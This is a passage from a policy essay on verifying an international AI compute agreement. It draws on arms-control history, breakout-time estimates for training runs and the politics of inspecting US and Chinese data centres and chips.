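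Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Some Western experts thought the violation mattered little. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the site, and they thought the radar was badly built and poorly suited to directing a missile defence. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar did violate the treaty. He said the leadership had taken four years to establish the facts.

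The accusation was right, although its most alarming interpretation was mistaken. Later Soviet accounts suggest that planners chose the site mainly because building in the Arctic would have cost more. Egel and Vaynman point out that the treaty survived the dispute, and that the two countries negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute continued.

The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about new radars the United States was installing in Greenland and Britain, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. The United States answered that it was modernising older radars that the treaty did not restrict, and it went ahead. Each government interpreted the treaty more strictly for its rival's radars than for its own. Since one was a democracy and the other a one-party state, rivalry explains this better than regime type does.

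### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls in an interview excerpted by van Heijst (2018) that officials considered the information "solid gold". They already had evidence of other Chinese arms sales to Iran, so they were inclined to believe the report.

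China denied the charge and at first refused an inspection. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and Washington persuaded ports in the Gulf to turn it away. China then agreed to a joint search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Chinese and Saudi inspectors went through all 600 containers while Americans watched, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993). The container the Americans most wanted to see held toys and ballpoint pens. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department called the affair "unfortunate" but did not formally apologise.

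Some American officials still believed the original report and told reporters privately that the crew must have unloaded the chemicals or dumped them at sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. One added that he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, only that people saw Washington act. The shipping company called dumping "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. American military attachés had also watched the ship for all 12 hours it was in port in Jakarta.

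Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, offered another explanation in the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. He said sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs stopped them. On this account, the American agent's report was accurate when he sent it, and nobody corrected it. Tkacik says the government never worked out whether China had set a trap or the intelligence was wrong.

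The search showed what was on the ship in September, not in July, so it did not strictly refute the dumping theory. But officials who adopted that theory only after the search failed were close to treating every result as a sign of guilt. The mistake also damaged later accusations. Tkacik recalls that Chinese officials brought up the *Yinhe* whenever the United States claimed to have intelligence about arms sales. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* describes American sanctions on people who supplied Iran with Chinese chemicals for chemical weapons, so the general suspicion had some basis even though this particular accusation failed.

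### Russia's 9M729 missile

Friend observes that when intelligence agencies accuse a state of cheating, proof is "rarely absolute and almost never provided to third parties". This was the main difficulty in the dispute over Russia's 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017.

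American officials gave their fullest explanation in November 2018. The treaty let a country test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. The officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 this way to well over 500 kilometres, then at shorter range from a mobile launcher, and that the two sets of tests together gave Russia a banned weapon. The United States did not publish the tracking data behind this account because the data might have revealed how it watches Russian tests.

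Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it invited foreign military attachés to see the missile's canister and launcher, but the United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could demand a better test. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, then tested a cruise missile from a similar launcher about two weeks after the treaty ended in August 2019.

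America's NATO allies accepted its accusation, and the Dutch government said its own information confirmed the violation. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at his country, and Ukrainian officials reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the American accusation was correct. But in 2018 a neutral country had to choose between the American and Russian accounts, and it had reason to hesitate because American intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong.

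The United States made all five accusations, all against communist or authoritarian states. It had no equally hostile democratic rival, so the accusations cannot show how it would have read the same evidence about one.

### Experiments on biased interpretation

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They tested how members of the American public interpret a costly signal, meaning a concession that a hostile government would be reluctant to make. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had needed reassurance least. Signals meant to reassure everyone therefore widened the gap in trust between hawks and doves.

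Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, but unbiased updating could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a concession is three times as likely from a sincere government as from a deceitful one. A dove who starts out 50 per cent sure that the government is deceitful falls to 25 per cent, while a hawk who starts at 95 per cent falls only to 86. The gap between them grows from 45 points to 61, although both gave the concession the same weight.

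People also seem to give bad news more weight than good news. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, *Quick on the Draw* found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. In an AI agreement, one anomaly might outweigh many clean reports.

Some experiments vary regime type directly. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country in dispute with the United States over a military base. The survey randomly described the country as a democracy or a dictatorship, and its leader either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat. The threat raised the share of people who expected an attack by 21.8 percentage points for the democracy and 23.7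 points for the dictatorship. The difference is not statistically significant, but its margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of regime type.

In a 2013 study by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, British and American respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support for bombing its nuclear sites was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 points lower in the United States, when the description called the country a democracy. The evidence of a weapons programme was the same in both versions. Calling the country a democracy mainly changed how threatening it seemed and whether attacking it seemed moral, so regime type affected what people wanted to do about the evidence more than whether they believed it.

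Neither experiment asked people to judge whether a country was keeping an agreement, and officials with access to intelligence may reason differently from the public. A more direct test would show officials the same anomaly at a data centre and vary only the country's regime, alliances and past record. On current findings, observers appear to read the same evidence differently, but rivalry and past cheating explain as much of the disagreement as regime type does.

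### Agreeing in advance what the evidence means

Governments can reduce these disagreements by settling some of them before anyone is under suspicion. They could agree, for example, that for every member, whatever its regime, one anomaly at a data centre leads to a question and two independent anomalies lead to a visit.

The rule for acting on anomalies trades off false alarms against missed violations. If a treaty covered 200 compliant data centres with one check a month, and the monitors had the same error rates as in the invented case, acting on every anomaly would produce about 120 false alarms a year. Requiring two independent anomalies in the same check would cut this to about 6, but the chance that a check catches a real violation would fall from 60 to 36 per cent. A government that badly fears its rival will want to act on every anomaly, while one that expects unfair accusations will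 want to require two.

Thresholds are of little use unless both sides trust the error rates used to set them. The nuclear test experiments of 1988 are a good model for measuring those rates. Engineers from both countries could run permitted and forbidden workloads on each type of chip, in both countries, and count how often the monitor misclassifies them. Observers would then have a shared estimate of how much weight to give an anomaly. The tests would not change their starting suspicions, and might miss tricks that a government had saved for real cheating.

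Shared data would have helped most with the *Yinhe* and the 9M729. Egel and Vaynman point out that a government can show treaty data to allies and adversaries without revealing its intelligence sources. Power readings and sealed logs from an AI agreement could be shared in the same way. A spy's tip about an undeclared site would lack this advantage, but it could help justify a visit that produced evidence everyone could see.

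### Who should judge

Many arms control agreements provide no data to argue about. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The bans at issue in the yellow rain dispute, for example, had no inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same centre's database to study who checks compliance when a treaty provides for checks. They counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body 47 per cent of the time. International bodies also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected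 each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, partly because its findings would be harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible, but their data cover who carried out inspections, not whether governments believed the findings. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, offers some indirect support from parallel surveys, in which Americans and Chinese trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with other bodies in between. Both publics might therefore initially trust an inspectorate's findings more than the rival government's accusations, but less than what their own leaders say.

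Mutual inspection has a strong record too. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification was, using weights they chose themselves. Two treaties on long-range nuclear arms, START I (59) and New START (57), scored highest, followed by the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 Iran deal (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. None of the top four was an agreement among democracies alone. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation, because only Iran had to open its nuclear sites, and the inspectors were international.

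Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states avoid requesting a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual compute readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would protect autocracies without allies from selective suspicion and reduce the leniency shown to allies. It would also make it much more important to calibrate the monitors well, because a biased monitor would repeatedly trigger inspections of the same country.

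An inspectorate can establish what happened at a site, but governments will still argue about what the treaty's words mean. Since 1972, American treaties with Moscow have set up joint commissions to discuss such disputes. The commissions discussed both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile without resolving either dispute. They also depend on both sides attending. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that Russia, after invading Ukraine, stopped taking part in New START's consultations as well as its inspections.

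## Whether verified restraint lasts

The last premise of the substitution claim concerns what happens when a new leader takes over or the current one changes his mind, but inspectors can report only what a country is doing now.

### After detection

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *Foreign Affairs* that detection would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its violation. A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) had distinguished four possible reactions: the anger of world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that went further.

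*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) explains why Iklé doubted most of these would work. World opinion soon moves on. The injured government may hold back to protect other plans, as Washington did with Pakistan in the 1980s. Restoring the balance leaves the cheat about where it would have been without the agreement, so it loses little by trying. Harsher measures might deter it, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

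Roberts adds that governments rarely punish violations that do not threaten them. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

Iklé was writing about covert violation, in which a state breaks the rules while pretending to keep them. A state can also withdraw openly, often under a clause that permits it, and then there is no hidden violation to detect. In a breakout, the state withdraws this way and rushes to build what the agreement forbade. Monitoring can warn of a breakout, but the warning is useful only if other states have time to respond.

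### How quickly a state could undo a pause

Suppose a country has one million AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10²⁰ a second, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The table gives the times for other runs and for countries with fewer chips.

| Size of run (operations) | 1,000,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
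|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 10²⁷ | 4 weeks | 9½ months | 8 years |

Real runs would take longer because the chips need fast connections, and engineers need data, working code and probably more than one attempt. But a government planning to leave could prepare much of this while still complying.

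A million H100s need about a gigawatt of power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that the fastest planned construction of a data centre that size takes 12 months. A country starting from an empty field would therefore need a year before it could begin the run, while a country that had paused its chips could finish in two weeks, even if the idle chips had been perfectly inspected.

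To make a pause slower to reverse, the parties would have to restrict the chips themselves, as the 2015 nuclear deal did with Iran's centrifuges. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into sealed storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. This lengthened the time it needed to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In the AI example, removing nine-tenths of the chips would lengthen the forbidden run from two weeks to five months.

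The same chips also run permitted AI services, so removing them would seriously disrupt civilian use. States could instead restrict the fast links between chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, so that a government would have to rewire them before a large run. Finke describes a scheme for shared control in which each state would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. However, a government might break the locks on chips it physically holds, and if it depends on those chips, the scheme would give a rival power over part of its economy. Finke does not count on such a scheme and expects that, without one, great powers would keep to an agreement mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

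He recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing. He chose that period because the fastest data centre took about that long to build, so the signatories could respond if an outsider started catching up. It offers less protection against another signatory with a million idle chips, which could ignore the notice period and complete eight of the two-week runs in that time. The 1922 naval treaty required two years' notice, and a battleship took far longer to build than one of these runs takes to complete.

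A pause also becomes riskier the longer it lasts if countries keep adding chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that freeze their AI at different levels while their compute doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start, it would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

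In Gan's model, compliance pays as long as

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Here m is the average number of times a month that monitoring would catch a cheat, and w is the number of months the other country has to respond. In Gan's example, the value of keeping the agreement (C) is 2.5, the value of an open race (R) is 1.0, and the value of a secret advance that succeeds (T) is 3.2. At the start, m has to be only 0.032, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. That is enough because both countries find a race much worse than the agreement, and Gan assumes that the other country would restart its own programme. Iklé's doubts about governments' willingness to respond apply to this assumption.

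Monitoring costs money, and neither country in the example will pay for an m above 0.056. The agreement therefore stops working when the window w falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and they can change when a country's ruler does. If the lagging country got a leader who valued control of advanced AI 25% more, the formula would require a window of about 8.9 months, and the agreement would stop working just before month 12, even though the monitoring technology would be as good as before.

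### Iran, North Korea and New START

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, which he had campaigned against. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then broke them in stages, largely in view of the inspectors. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

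Verification had worked in the narrow sense, since it showed that the dictatorship was complying. It could not keep the democracy in the deal.

North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the NPT a day before it was due to take effect. The next year, it froze its plutonium programme under a deal with Washington. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which stayed in the country and contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped promised deliveries of fuel oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it said it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. It then extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in 2006.

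The frozen fuel rods are a close parallel to idle chips. Inspectors knew where they were stored until the day the inspectors had to leave, and nothing then prevented the government from using the rods.

An election brought in the president who left the Iran deal. North Korea, by contrast, accepted the freeze and later ended it under the same leader, Kim Jong Il. But a new American administration had taken a harder line in between, so turnover in a democracy may have contributed to this failure too.

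New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it stayed in force through Donald Trump's first term. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used its only permitted extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

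Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, according to *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. On the last day, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead, as Albertson (2026) recounts in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*. Interests had changed as well as leaders. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the security environment was "night and day" compared with 2010, partly because China's arsenal was growing rapidly.

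### Elections and unchecked rulers

In *No Losers*, the American scholar Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for governments without opposition parties or free media. If this is right, better verification mainly reduces cheating, the failure more typical of autocracies. The agreements that still fail would more often end with a democracy openly withdrawing.

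But Perkovich's pattern is mostly about two countries, and power may explain it as well as regime type does. He notes that many foreign observers think the United States leaves agreements because it is strong enough to avoid severe consequences. North Korea, a weak dictatorship, both cheated and withdrew.

Elections give a government's partners reason to doubt that its restraint will last. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* uses game theory to model negotiations with a government that may soon lose office to a successor who does not honour its agreements. Even a formal treaty may not remove this doubt. Ratner points out in *The Leftovers* that American treaties have the force of law and should in theory bind every president, unlike less formal deals such as the one with Iran. In practice, President George W. Bush needed only six months' notice to leave the 1972 treaty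 on missile defences, although the Senate had approved it and Russia was complying.

Studies of other kinds of commitment suggest that a change of ruler can matter more in autocracies. In a 2009 study of military alliances, the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that states were more likely to break their commitments after a leader with different supporters took over, mainly in non-democracies. A democracy's courts, legislature and civil service may limit how far a new leader can change policy. However, a promise to help an ally may be easier to keep than a promise not to arm against a rival.

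*Same as the Old Boss?* examines rivals from 1918 to 2007 and finds no simple advantage for either regime type. Disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters and autocrats who inherited their predecessor's supporters. This suggests that a verified agreement might come under the most strain early in these leaders' tenures. The study measures escalation, not treaty exit, so it can't show how often such agreements would end.

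Verified restraint can survive the collapse of the regime that agreed to it. The Soviet Union signed START I, New START's predecessor, in July 1991 and dissolved that December. Russia and three other former Soviet republics took over its obligations under the treaty, which came into force in 1994 and ran until 2009.

The evidence does not show which regime is the greater risk overall, but the timing of the risk differs. A democracy's rivals know when its next election will be, but may have no warning that an autocrat is about to die or change his mind. Knowing the date helps if a breakout takes years, but could make things worse if one takes two weeks. An American president takes office about 11 weeks after the election, which is enough time for five of the training runs in the example. A rival that expected the winner to leave the agreement might leave first.

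### Political upheaval as an opening

A change of leader can endanger restraint, but in *Enemies in Agreement* Vaynman argues that it also makes arms control more likely in the first place. She attributes this to domestic political volatility, meaning changes such as a new leader, a new cabinet or public unrest that could shift a country's foreign policy. Volatility makes foreign governments less sure of their old judgement about the country, and Vaynman describes two ways this can lead to an agreement.

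Countries that trusted each other and relied on informal restraint may now hedge by seeking a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Bitter rivals that refused to sign anything because they expected cheating may now see some chance that the other side would comply, but they will risk an agreement only with intrusive monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk can become worthwhile. Suppose a government gains 0.7 from a deal with inspections if its rival complies and loses 0.6 if the rival tries to cheat. If the government is 90 per cent sure that the rival will cheat, it expects to lose 0.47 by signing. If upheaval in the rival country lowers this to 50 per cent, it expects to gain 0.05. Without inspections, it might gain 1 from compliance and lose 3 from undetected cheating, so at 50 per cent it would still expect to lose 1. With inspections,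 then, greater uncertainty about the new leader can be enough to justify signing, even if the government does not believe he is a reformer.

In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested the theory on arms control agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Controlling for other causes, she found that both leadership change and unrest made an agreement more likely, and that their effect on monitoring depended on how well the two countries had got on before. She also included pairs of countries that signed nothing, which was important because leaders change so often that almost any treaty will follow some change. But agreements are rare. Vaynman has identified about 225 since 1713, fewer than one a year, so even a large relative increase would leave most upheavals without one.

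Her case studies fit the theory to different degrees. In 1987, American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The INF Treaty, with its intrusive inspections, fits the risk-taking path well. However, the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without signing such a treaty, which suggests that who took over mattered, and not just the uncertainty that followed.

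India and Pakistan had new leaders when they agreed in 1999 to warn each other of missile tests, and Vaynman treats the agreement as hedging. But both countries had also tested nuclear weapons the year before, which gave them a strong reason to talk regardless of who was in power. The evidence from Iran is mixed. Hassan Rouhani's election as president in 2013 preceded the nuclear deal, but after the protests of 2009 Iran had backed out of a smaller deal to exchange nuclear fuel, partly because domestic rivals of the president at the time attacked it.

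Other writers put less weight on uncertainty. Just Security attributes the major treaties of the late Cold War to the easing of the ideological conflict. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks leaders negotiate seriously when they fear what will happen without an agreement, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis to create this fear. The 1963 test ban supports him, since Kennedy and Khrushchev were already in office before the crisis. Vaynman accepts that agreements also happen in stable times, so these accounts limit her theory more than they refute it.

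If she is even partly right, domestic politics helps decide when governments seek verification at all. This is a problem for the substitution claim, but it doesn't affect only one type of regime, because democracies change leaders often and autocracies rarely but sometimes drastically. It also makes it harder to judge how long agreements last, because if rivals sign intrusive agreements mainly in unsettled times, many will begin with a partner whose politics may soon change again. An election in Iran helped produce the nuclear deal, and an election in the United States ended it less than three years after it took effect. Rivals that reached an AI agreement in such a period would have good reason to remove or disable chips early, while the leaders who wanted the agreement were still in office.

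## What the United States and China would each have to open

An AI agreement would achieve little without the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers. By early December 2026, neither government had said which inspections of its own data centres it would accept. Their answers would depend on who owns the data centres, what else runs there and what each government wants to hide from the other.

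### American sites

Private companies own most of the largest American AI data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build their own, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing. Outsiders can use permits and company reports to estimate the number of chips at many of these sites. The secrets inside are mostly about AI models, including unreleased ones, and how they are trained.

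Some of the same companies also work for the armed forces. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The cloud companies run classified work in separate facilities, so inspectors could check a commercial site without seeing any of that work.

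Inspectors would also have to check the US government's own computers. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 chips that can train AI models as well as simulate warheads. If each did as much useful work as an H100, El Capitan could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a week. Inspectors would want to know what it had been used for, and American officials would be very reluctant to show them.

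### Chinese sites

In China, technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own data centers, as do state-owned telecom companies and local governments. If the leadership decided to open these sites, no owner could realistically stop it in court.

Military and civilian work are harder to separate in China than in the United States. A 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services, and government policy encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. China's national supercomputing centres serve universities and weather forecasters, but a military university developed some of their best-known machines. In 2015 the United States restricted exports to that university and three of the centres because it believed the machines were supporting work on nuclear explosives. Chinese centres later stopped entering their newest machines in the international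 ranking of supercomputers, reportedly to avoid further sanctions.

Chinese police forces also buy a great deal of AI. An inspector at a data centre that also handles police work might learn how the authorities watch their own citizens, which could affect the Communist Party's hold on power as well as national defence. But outsiders don't know how many of the largest training clusters share a building with police or military work. If few do, few inspections would risk exposing it.

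Chinese developers have usually let anyone download their best models, so an inspector would learn less from seeing one than from seeing a closed American model. This practice may be changing. MacCarthy writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users.

### What a count of chips would reveal

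China's most sensitive commercial secret may be its chip supply. FDD Action (2026), an American group that campaigns for tighter export controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that the United States bars China from buying. It also mentions an investigation into how chips made by TSMC ended up in a Huawei AI processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed there is "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking.

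Inspectors who recorded the serial number of every chip in China could settle the question, but they could also help Washington trace the smugglers. A Chinese company that fully complied with the AI agreement might therefore have to hand over proof that it had evaded American export controls. Saddam Hussein's officials took a similar risk whenever they admitted past violations. The two governments could agree on an amnesty for chips that their owners declared by a certain date, but Congress would probably dislike it.

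A cap on training would also require inspectors to know how fast China's own chips are. A site with 100,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they are as fast as H100s, but only half as many if they are half as fast. Measuring their speed would also show how well the export controls were working. Beijing could keep the speed secret by letting inspectors treat every Chinese chip as an H100. But if the chips were half as fast, a Chinese run would look twice as large as it was, and China would reach the cap sooner. Inspectors who followed new chips out of Chinese factories would still learn how many the factories made.

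US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, inspectors would confirm a weakness. If China has more or better chips than he thinks, what inspectors found would give American officials a reason to tighten export controls. Beijing has a motive for secrecy either way, and a democratic China with the same shortage would have it too.

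With 2026 technology, the United States probably has more to lose from inspection of the work itself, because inspectors would sometimes need to read code and the most valuable code is American. Sealed checks could one day hide the code and the models from inspectors, but not the number of chips. Better privacy technology would therefore protect the American lead in models more than it would protect China's secrets about its chips.

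### Location checks and the H20

China has already objected to a much milder form of monitoring. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), from that July, allowed methods including visits to the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed signals to a trusted server.

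On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. In its statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes in translation, the regulator cited the lawmakers' proposals and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies". It did not describe any back door that Chinese engineers had found.

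Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and quotes Nvidia's denial that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. CTILS's *China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe* (2025) reports that Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, called summoning a company over security concerns normal international practice. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials reportedly discouraged them from buying the H20 in the weeks after the summons. The summons is therefore uncertain evidence of how much the regulator feared a back door.

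Nvidia, which had customers to reassure in both countries, said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the statement in English and Chinese and called such controls "permanent flaws" that would help hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location checks would create new weaknesses. The security objection is strongest against a remote off switch. A chip that only replies to a timed message does not have to let anyone control it, though the extra software gives attackers one more thing to target.

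Nvidia's industry association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not confirm his account and had put nothing in writing. But on 30 November the company said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show US auditors where their chips are.

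By then the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had added it to the annual defence bill, along with two others that would limit China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman who had to approve the bills agreed to keep all three in the final version, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

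The checks may be looser than the debate suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version of the act that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks and makes on-site visits only one option. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a buyer could move chips before the inspectors came.

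China's objection to this bill is also poor evidence of what it would accept in an agreement. The bill covers chips that leave the United States and does nothing to open American data centres, so Washington would get all the information and give Beijing nothing in return.

The companion bills may make an agreement harder to verify. One would bar companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling China the weaker H200. If Chinese data centres end up full of Chinese chips, monitoring devices built into American chips will show very little there. Inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factories and on equipment that Beijing had helped design.

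### Rivalry or regime type

The United States is similarly suspicious of Chinese technology. It has pressed its allies to remove Huawei equipment from their telephone networks, and MacCarthy notes that the Defense Department bans Chinese AI models from government systems. He also reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which they said allowed American surveillance. A democracy and a one-party state have accused each other of the same thing, so rivalry explains the fear of back doors better than regime type does.

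The table asks which objections would remain if both countries were democracies but still rivals.

| Objection | Evidence so far | If both were democracies |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's hardware may contain a back door | Chinese questions about Nvidia; American action against Huawei | Would remain |
| Inspections would help the other side enforce export controls | No official statement; a likely Chinese concern | Would remain as long as the controls did |
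| Inspectors could help steal models | American complaints about theft by Chinese developers | Would remain |
| Inspectors could see how the police watch citizens | No official statement; likelier from China | Would probably weaken |
| Employees could talk privately to foreigners | Chinese secrecy laws; American laws on classified work | Would weaken, except for classified work |
| Courts could keep inspectors out of private sites | American rules on search warrants | Could apply on both sides |

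In the H20 dispute, Chinese officials raised only the objection about back doors. The two objections that would weaken in a democracy are inferences from how China is governed. They may still matter, since a government is unlikely to announce that it fears what its employees would say.

Beijing's treatment of independent evaluators may offer a better clue. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect an AI company's training data and algorithms. But no Chinese rule gives an independent outsider continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model. American law doesn't provide for this either, though Amodei has proposed putting evaluators inside laboratories. An American company can, however, invite a critic in without asking the ruling party.

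### Monitoring citizens as well as chips

Equipment that shows inspectors how companies use chips could also help a government watch its own people. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, for example, a data centre's operator has to store the data that enters and leaves it in case inspectors ask for a sample. At a chatbot company, that data would include users' conversations, and the government could order the company to hand them over. A processor that can block forbidden training runs could also block a model that criticises the government.

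Some rulers would see this as a benefit. China already reviews the content of AI services before the public can use them, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt this system to restrict models for safety reasons. Monitoring hardware could make these controls harder to evade, so Beijing might welcome the devices but still refuse to let foreigners read their reports.

Americans would be more likely to fight the devices in public. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's position to Apple's in 2016, when it refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. A similar dispute over AI chips could delay an agreement for years. But elections don't guarantee restraint. In 2013, leaked documents showed that US intelligence agencies were collecting users' data from the country's largest internet companies. MacCarthy writes that US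 officials now use export controls to decide which American AI models the public may use.

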